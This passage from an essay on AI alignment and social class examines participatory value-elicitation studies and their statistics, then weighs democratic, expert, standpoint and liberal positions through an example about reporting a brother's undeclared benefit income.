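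The scoring method for the full version also favours criteria that the researchers supplied. Everyone who saw a prompt rated the six ready-made criteria, but only the author of a new criterion rated it. The formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average rating. This sensibly guards against eccentric suggestions, but it gives less weight to concerns that the researchers didn't anticipate.

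In a follow-up, 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. An individual preferred the higher-scoring answer of a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predict the average participant's preferences fairly well but any particular person's poorly. Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results for separate groups where people disagree, as a study of class would have to do.

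### Principles from the American public

In an earlier project, members of the public proposed principles instead of judging answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed statements about how an AI should behave and voted on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates and unusable ones.

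The sample was matched to the population on income, so this is the closest of these exercises to a test with a cross-section of classes. But the researchers only admitted people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter had produced too much unusable material. The filter may well have excluded more people with little schooling than graduates.

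The method then selected for agreement. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

consensus score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the public's constitution. If 95% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, it would score 0.76 and get in. With 95% and 50%, it would score 0.475 and fail. The rule protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but it also removes any principle that matters a lot to one class but not the other. Huang and colleagues found little polarization overall, perhaps partly because the statements were general. People who agree that an AI should be "respectful" can still disagree about what respect requires.

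About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was using for Claude at the time. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, showing every side of a question, and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Its principles more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. They also included obeying the law and showing good manners in every situation, so they reflected some respect for convention.

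The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed equally well in language and mathematics, and separately hired raters found them about equally helpful. The raters judged the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly less harmful, by a margin equivalent to being preferred in about 53% of comparisons. The model trained on the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine areas of a standard test, including socioeconomic status.

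The public's model was more likely to answer questions that have a factual answer. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it gave the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. It refused more often when asked for political opinions. Both models' answers were closest to the opinions of liberal Americans, and the public's principles did not measurably change that lean. This is the most useful result for the question of class, because a group that resembled the country by income wrote many of the rules. The lean may have come from pretraining or from the human feedback that both models shared, or principles that nearly everyone accepts may be too general to affect it.

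Huang and colleagues did not compare the votes of richer and poorer participants, citing privacy and the risk of seeming to speak for particular groups. We therefore don't know whether low-income participants proposed different principles, or which of their proposals failed the consensus test.

### How many people a test of class would need

The obvious next step is to split the existing data by education and, where possible, occupation. Whether that would settle anything depends on the size of the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the 5% level, a study needs about this many people in each:

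n = 15.7 / d²

That is about 175 people per group for a gap of 0.3, and about 485 for a gap of 0.18, the approximate education gap in the authority foundation.

Those figures hold only if the study measures each person's outlook perfectly, which a handful of ratings can't do. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in single ratings reflects lasting differences between people, and the rest depends on the particular answer or on chance. With 20 ratings from each person, the study would need about 700 people per group to detect a gap of 0.18. With six, it would need about 1,200.

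PRISM has 878 participants with at least a bachelor's degree and 613 without one. On the same assumptions, and counting each conversation as one rating (about six per person), it could detect an education gap of about 0.24 standard deviations. With only the 386 participants living in the United States, the smallest detectable gap would be nearly half a standard deviation. Participants also chose their own topics, so few of them rated answers to the same moral question. OpenAI's participants ranked answers to shared prompts. If half of the 1,000 had degrees and each ranked answers to 20 prompts, that trial could detect a gap of about 0.21 standard deviations. Existing data could therefore reveal a large class difference, but finding no difference would not rule out one of the size found in surveys of moral values.

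Occupational differences are harder to test because the groups are smaller. If one participant in ten did manual work, comparing them with everyone else would take about 3,900 people. Recruiting by occupation from the start would be cheaper, with 700 manual workers and 700 professionals in one country all ranking answers to the same 20 moral questions. The researchers could then train one model on each group's rankings, as Ali and colleagues did for politics, and compare the two models' answers to a user's question about the family that ate its dog.

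## Arguments about whether a specification should reflect class differences

Even if researchers ran that trial and found that the model trained on manual workers' rankings gave clearly different moral advice from the one trained on professionals' rankings, the developer would still have to decide which model to release. Whether a skew towards one class's views is a fault depends on whose views ought to count and why.

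Some class skews in a chatbot's values look welcome. In the British data, a degree reduced racial prejudice, and few people would want a chatbot made more prejudiced so that it better represented people without degrees. It is less obvious that a chatbot should share technology founders' view that florists may fairly raise their prices on a holiday. A model that represented every class perfectly could also be wrong. Iason Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same, so developers can't make AI ethical merely by copying what people now choose.

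There are at least four positions on what a developer should do about a skew, and an example helps to distinguish them. A user asks whether she should report her brother, who receives unemployment benefit and has not declared the cash he earns from repairing bicycles, about $40 a week.

### A say for the people affected

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, starts from what John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, which is that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value that evidence and argument are unlikely to resolve. A developer who builds AI on one moral doctrine therefore imposes it on people who don't accept it, even if the doctrine is true. If the technology is powerful, this could become a form of domination. Gabriel adds the premise that people are free and equal, and concludes that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair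 rather than for the one true morality.

He suggests three ways to find them. People might already agree on some principles for different reasons, as many do on human rights. They might vote, or they might choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of a version of the veil, with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their own position more often chose principles that favoured the worst-off, and neither politics nor attitudes to risk explained the difference. But experimenters can't make people forget their moral beliefs. A lawyer who doesn't know whether she will end up rich or poor still thinks like a lawyer, so the method may correct for self-interest but not for professional outlook.

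Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that the industry's usual goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neglect the need to justify AI systems to the people they affect. By this standard, a lean towards professionals' values could be a fault even if those values were good. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds a practical reason for wide participation, which is that nobody has a monopoly on the truth.

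Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, doubt that an AI system necessarily coerces anyone. If an assistant refuses to buy meat, its owner can use another assistant or go to the shop. They compare this to a supermarket that sells only vegan food, which coerces nobody as long as people can easily shop elsewhere. On this view, users who dislike a chatbot's values need a competing chatbot to switch to rather than a vote on those values. Steingrüber and Baum also warn that whatever everyone can agree on may include too little to guide a model.

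The reply is that leaving may be hard. All six model families that Chalkidis reviewed had roughly the same three goals, so switching supplier might make little difference. Many people also have no choice of supplier, because an employer or a benefits office picks the model that assesses them. Steingrüber and Baum accept that a system can become coercive once it is the standard, and recommend safeguards against monopolies and models with overly uniform values. People's claim to a say is therefore strongest where they can't avoid a model's decisions, and weaker where they can ignore its advice.

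Hiring more manual workers as annotators would not satisfy this claim. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that collecting the public's ratings doesn't make a model's contested decisions legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum think such criticism confuses rankings, a technique for putting values into a model, with the choice of those values, which either experts or the public could make. Both arguments imply that a varied team of annotators can still be carrying out somebody else's decisions.

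### Moral expertise

Somebody who cares more about right answers than fair procedures might defend the skew. If education improves moral judgment, a model that sides with educated people may be right more often. Schuster and Kilov quote Peter Singer's argument that people who know the moral concepts and arguments, and have plenty of time to think, should reach sound conclusions more often than people who lack both. Singer was writing about moral philosophers, so extending his argument to the professional class requires assuming that a degree in law or engineering brings some of the same advantage.

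It is also hard to check who the moral experts are, because moral judgments have no equivalent of the laboratory test that can be run when two dermatologists disagree about a mole. Researchers can at least check whether philosophers' judgments stay the same when only irrelevant details change.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the questions affected professional philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. They tested this again in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two acts from trolley problems, flipping the switch and pushing or dropping a person into the vehicle's path. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as equally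 good or bad when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second.

Wording mattered even more. In puzzles about a disease or a nuclear accident, participants chose between saving some people for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the options described deaths, 79% of philosophers and 83% of other academics chose the gamble. When the options described the same outcomes in terms of lives saved, only 32% of philosophers and 43% of other academics did. Making participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects.

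Both groups had graduate degrees, so this experiment can't show whether education helps. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, come closer to testing this by comparing moral philosophers with laypeople on five kinds of misleading wording. Overall, the wording affected laypeople somewhat more, but the difference was not significant. In one story, a man can save five swimmers by diverting a shark towards a fisherman. Only laypeople's answers depended significantly on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The philosophers' one advantage might be due to chance, since the researchers tested five effects and did not correct for the number of tests.

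These results are a good reason not to defer to philosophers' verdicts on particular cases, but they are weaker evidence about philosophers' reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were better at weighing arguments than groups such as schoolteachers. These skills could help a specification's writers notice when two rules conflict, whichever class's values the rules express.

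Wanting right answers can also be a reason to widen the electorate. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and voters judge independently, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But people with the same upbringing and education may make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two voters' judgments is 0.05, the whole group is about as informative as 20 independent people, whose majority would be right about two thirds of the time. Drawing half the voters from another class would raise that to about 40 independent people, provided that one class's shared mistakes were unrelated to the other's.

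Steingrüber and Baum note that experts could use the theorem too, by voting among themselves. They also point out that the theorem assumes moral questions have correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with an argument for voting based on doubt about whether they do.

### Harms that professionals may miss

Standpoint theory offers a different reason to include people from lower classes. As González Barman and colleagues summarize it, the theory holds that social position, including class, affects what people notice. People in subordinate positions know both their own circumstances and the dominant group's assumptions, so they may see things that others miss. The paper's example is primatology, where researchers explained social hierarchies mainly by the behaviour of males until more women entered the field and drew attention to what females did.

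The argument rests on the information that people in different classes can provide, not on an entitlement to influence. It doesn't require a group's influence to match its size, since one person who notices a harmful rule may be more useful than a thousand who approve of it. It also doesn't imply that cleaners are right whenever they disagree with lawyers.

OpenAI's lists of protected groups omit social class, which may be a blind spot of this kind. The instructions for InstructGPT's annotators already left it out, although they named veteran status and genetic information. Someone who had lost out on a job because of their accent or address might have suggested adding class, even if OpenAI was only following discrimination law.

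Jakesch and colleagues found some evidence against a simple version of the theory. Americans who reported experiencing discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness first. But the survey measured how much people valued fairness, not how well they could spot unfair treatment. Researchers could test the theory better by giving the same draft rules to people in different occupations, recording which problems each group predicted, and checking which ones occurred after release.

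A harder problem is that people can get used to bad treatment. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity or hope may become reconciled to deprivation and want less. Somebody who has always dealt with rude officials may see nothing wrong with a rude chatbot. Standpoint theorists usually reply that people gain insight by comparing their experiences of hardship and thinking about the causes, not automatically from the hardship itself. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can say that anyone who missed a harm had not yet done the necessary thinking.

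### Leaving people to their own codes

A liberal might avoid choosing between the moral views of different classes by limiting what the model judges. John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. Under a specification based on this principle, the model would let users live by their own moral codes, whether religious or secular, strict or permissive, and would object only when someone else might be harmed.

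This position also gives a reason not to count every moral opinion equally. Gabriel warns that many people have preferences about others' sexuality or private behaviour, and that automatically counting these preferences could restrict other people's freedom. Even if most users disapproved of the family that ate its dog, the family could reasonably ask why the majority's disgust should decide what a chatbot tells them.

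The objection is that this rule is not neutral. Treating loyalty or purity as a personal taste that others may ignore contradicts the view that it is a moral duty, and the interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia suggest that this would suit students better than low-SES adults. The rule also needs an agreed definition of harm, and the dispute over the harmless stories shows how hard it is to agree on one.

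Liberals can answer that no rule affects everyone equally, and that theirs at least leaves people who value loyalty free to act on that value. This argument works quite well for deciding which tasks a model should refuse, but less well when a user asks whether something is wrong, because "that's up to you" is also an answer to the moral question.

Schuster and Kilov argue that AI systems making contested decisions across a society must take sides. This is certainly true of a self-driving car that has to distribute risk between passengers and pedestrians. A chatbot is less constrained because it can describe a disagreement. To do so fairly, it should report that some people think eating the dog is wrong for everyone, not just that customs differ.

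### The brother's undeclared earnings

The four positions lead to different replies to the woman who asks about her brother.

| Position | Reply | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair representation | The answer, or the refusal to give one, that people affected chose through a fair process | A new vote or agreement |
| Moral expertise | A recommendation based on the best available arguments | Better arguments or different experts |
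| Standpoint theory | Questions that professionals might overlook, such as whether he knew he had to declare the money and what his children would live on if payments stopped | What claimants and benefits staff know from experience |
| Liberal neutrality | The relevant law and likely consequences, with no verdict and no help in hiding the money | Evidence of greater harm to others |

These replies don't depend on guessing how a class would answer. In the Dutch panel, people with higher combined status were less willing to excuse false social security claims, but someone can condemn that fraud and still refuse to report a brother who commits it. People who live on benefits might be lenient because they know how little the money buys, or strict because each fraud makes officials suspect them too.

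A fair vote might not produce a clear winner. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers: report him, talk to him, or stay out of it. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers talking, then staying out, then reporting. The third prefers staying out, then reporting, then talking. Two thirds of people prefer reporting to talking, two thirds prefer talking to staying out, and two thirds prefer staying out to reporting. If people vote on two answers at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Gabriel mentions many such problems in voting theory, though he doesn't think they make democratic choice pointless.

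Experts who disagree could use a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which Steingrüber and Baum describe. It weights each moral view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts give a 60% chance to the view that relatives deserve no special treatment, and that on this view reporting the brother is 2 points better than talking to him. They give a 40% chance to the view that family loyalty comes first, on which reporting is 5 points worse. The expected difference is:

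0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8

The model should therefore advise her to talk to him. If the experts gave the first view more than about a 71% chance, it should advise her to report him. If the experts came disproportionately from one class, their weights could change the advice, and the calculation would still look impartial. Gabriel objects that people with different weights would have no reason to accept the result.

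Neutrality is difficult here because the fraud harms others, though only slightly. The harm principle can justify refusing to help the brother hide his income. But it doesn't settle his sister's question, which is whether she has a duty to stop a harm she did not cause. A reply that leaves the choice to her may disappoint both users who think betraying a brother is wrong and users who think protecting him is corrupt.

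### One default, several defaults or a seat at the table

Developers could respond to class differences by changing the model's answers or by changing who writes the rules. To illustrate the first approach, suppose that 40% of users have degrees and 80% of them prefer answer A to a moral question, while 55% of users without degrees prefer answer B. A wins with 59% of the overall vote, although most users without degrees, the larger group, prefer B.

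| Remedy | Users who get the answer they reject |
|---|---|
| Give everyone the majority's answer | 41% |
| Choose at random, giving A 59% of the time | 48% |
| Give each class its own majority's answer, with class always known | 35% |
| The same, but guessing each user's class wrongly a third of the time | 45% |

The majority default is simple and public, and anyone can see what they disagree with. But if the classes split in a similar way on many questions, the smaller or less united class would have little influence on any of them.

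A lottery would avoid this. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, presents fairness as respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. Each side would prevail some of the time. But two sisters could get opposite advice about the same brother, and a user could keep asking until she got the answer she wanted. Random choice seems better suited to dividing scarce goods than to giving moral advice.

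Several fixed defaults would be more predictable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows principles to vary to some degree with local customs and contexts. Competing companies could also offer models with different values, but this variety would help only people who can afford to choose and know what they are choosing. If one product became known as the model for manual workers, its developer might put less effort into it.

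In the example, personalizing by class helps little even with perfect information about each user's class. It reduces the share of users who get the answer they reject by only 6 percentage points compared with the majority default, because people within each class disagree so much. If the model guesses class wrongly one time in three, personalization does worse than ignoring class. The errors could also be insulting. A working-class user who thinks the brother should face the consequences might get a lecture on family loyalty because the model stereotyped her from her spelling.

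The model could instead ask what matters to her, which requires no guess about her class and respects people who disagree with their neighbours. But it might then tell her only what she already believes. To avoid this, it could use her values to decide what to discuss first and still mention the best argument for the other side.

Reserving seats for people from particular occupations would change who writes the rules. González Barman and colleagues propose that a varied panel decide on annotators' instructions, with members chosen at first by obvious criteria such as age, gender, religion, education and nationality. They also suggest experiments that slightly over-represent marginalized groups among annotators. A developer could add occupation to the panel's criteria and reserve places for drivers, care workers and electricians. This remedy fits standpoint theory best, since these members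 may raise problems that would not come up in a vote on finished answers.

One seat per class would be too few. If a class divides 55 to 45 on a question, a single member can hold only one of those views. Three randomly chosen members have a 74% chance of including both views, and five have a 93% chance. Even then, a confident lawyer may dominate the discussion, and a care worker on shifts may be unable to attend. González Barman and colleagues recommend active mediation to deal with unequal power. Paying members for lost work would also help.

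Somebody also has to decide which views the panel may consider. González Barman and colleagues would not let racist or sexist values guide the instructions, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for setting limits. They admit that the limits are hard to set, and ask whether evaluators should include a religious fundamentalist with an implicitly sexist outlook. If only graduates set these limits, they may exclude traditional views that are more common among people with less schooling before anyone from that group can defend them.

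Steingrüber and Baum favour combining experts and the public, at least for some uses, and divide the work into three steps: identifying the relevant reasons, judging their strength, and reaching a verdict. Different people could do each step. For the question about the brother, former claimants and benefits staff could list the facts and harms to consider. A broad sample of the public could decide how much weight loyalty and fairness deserve, and whether the model should give a verdict at all. Ethicists could then check whether the answer is consistent with the one the model gives a user whose employer, rather than her brother, is cheating the state.
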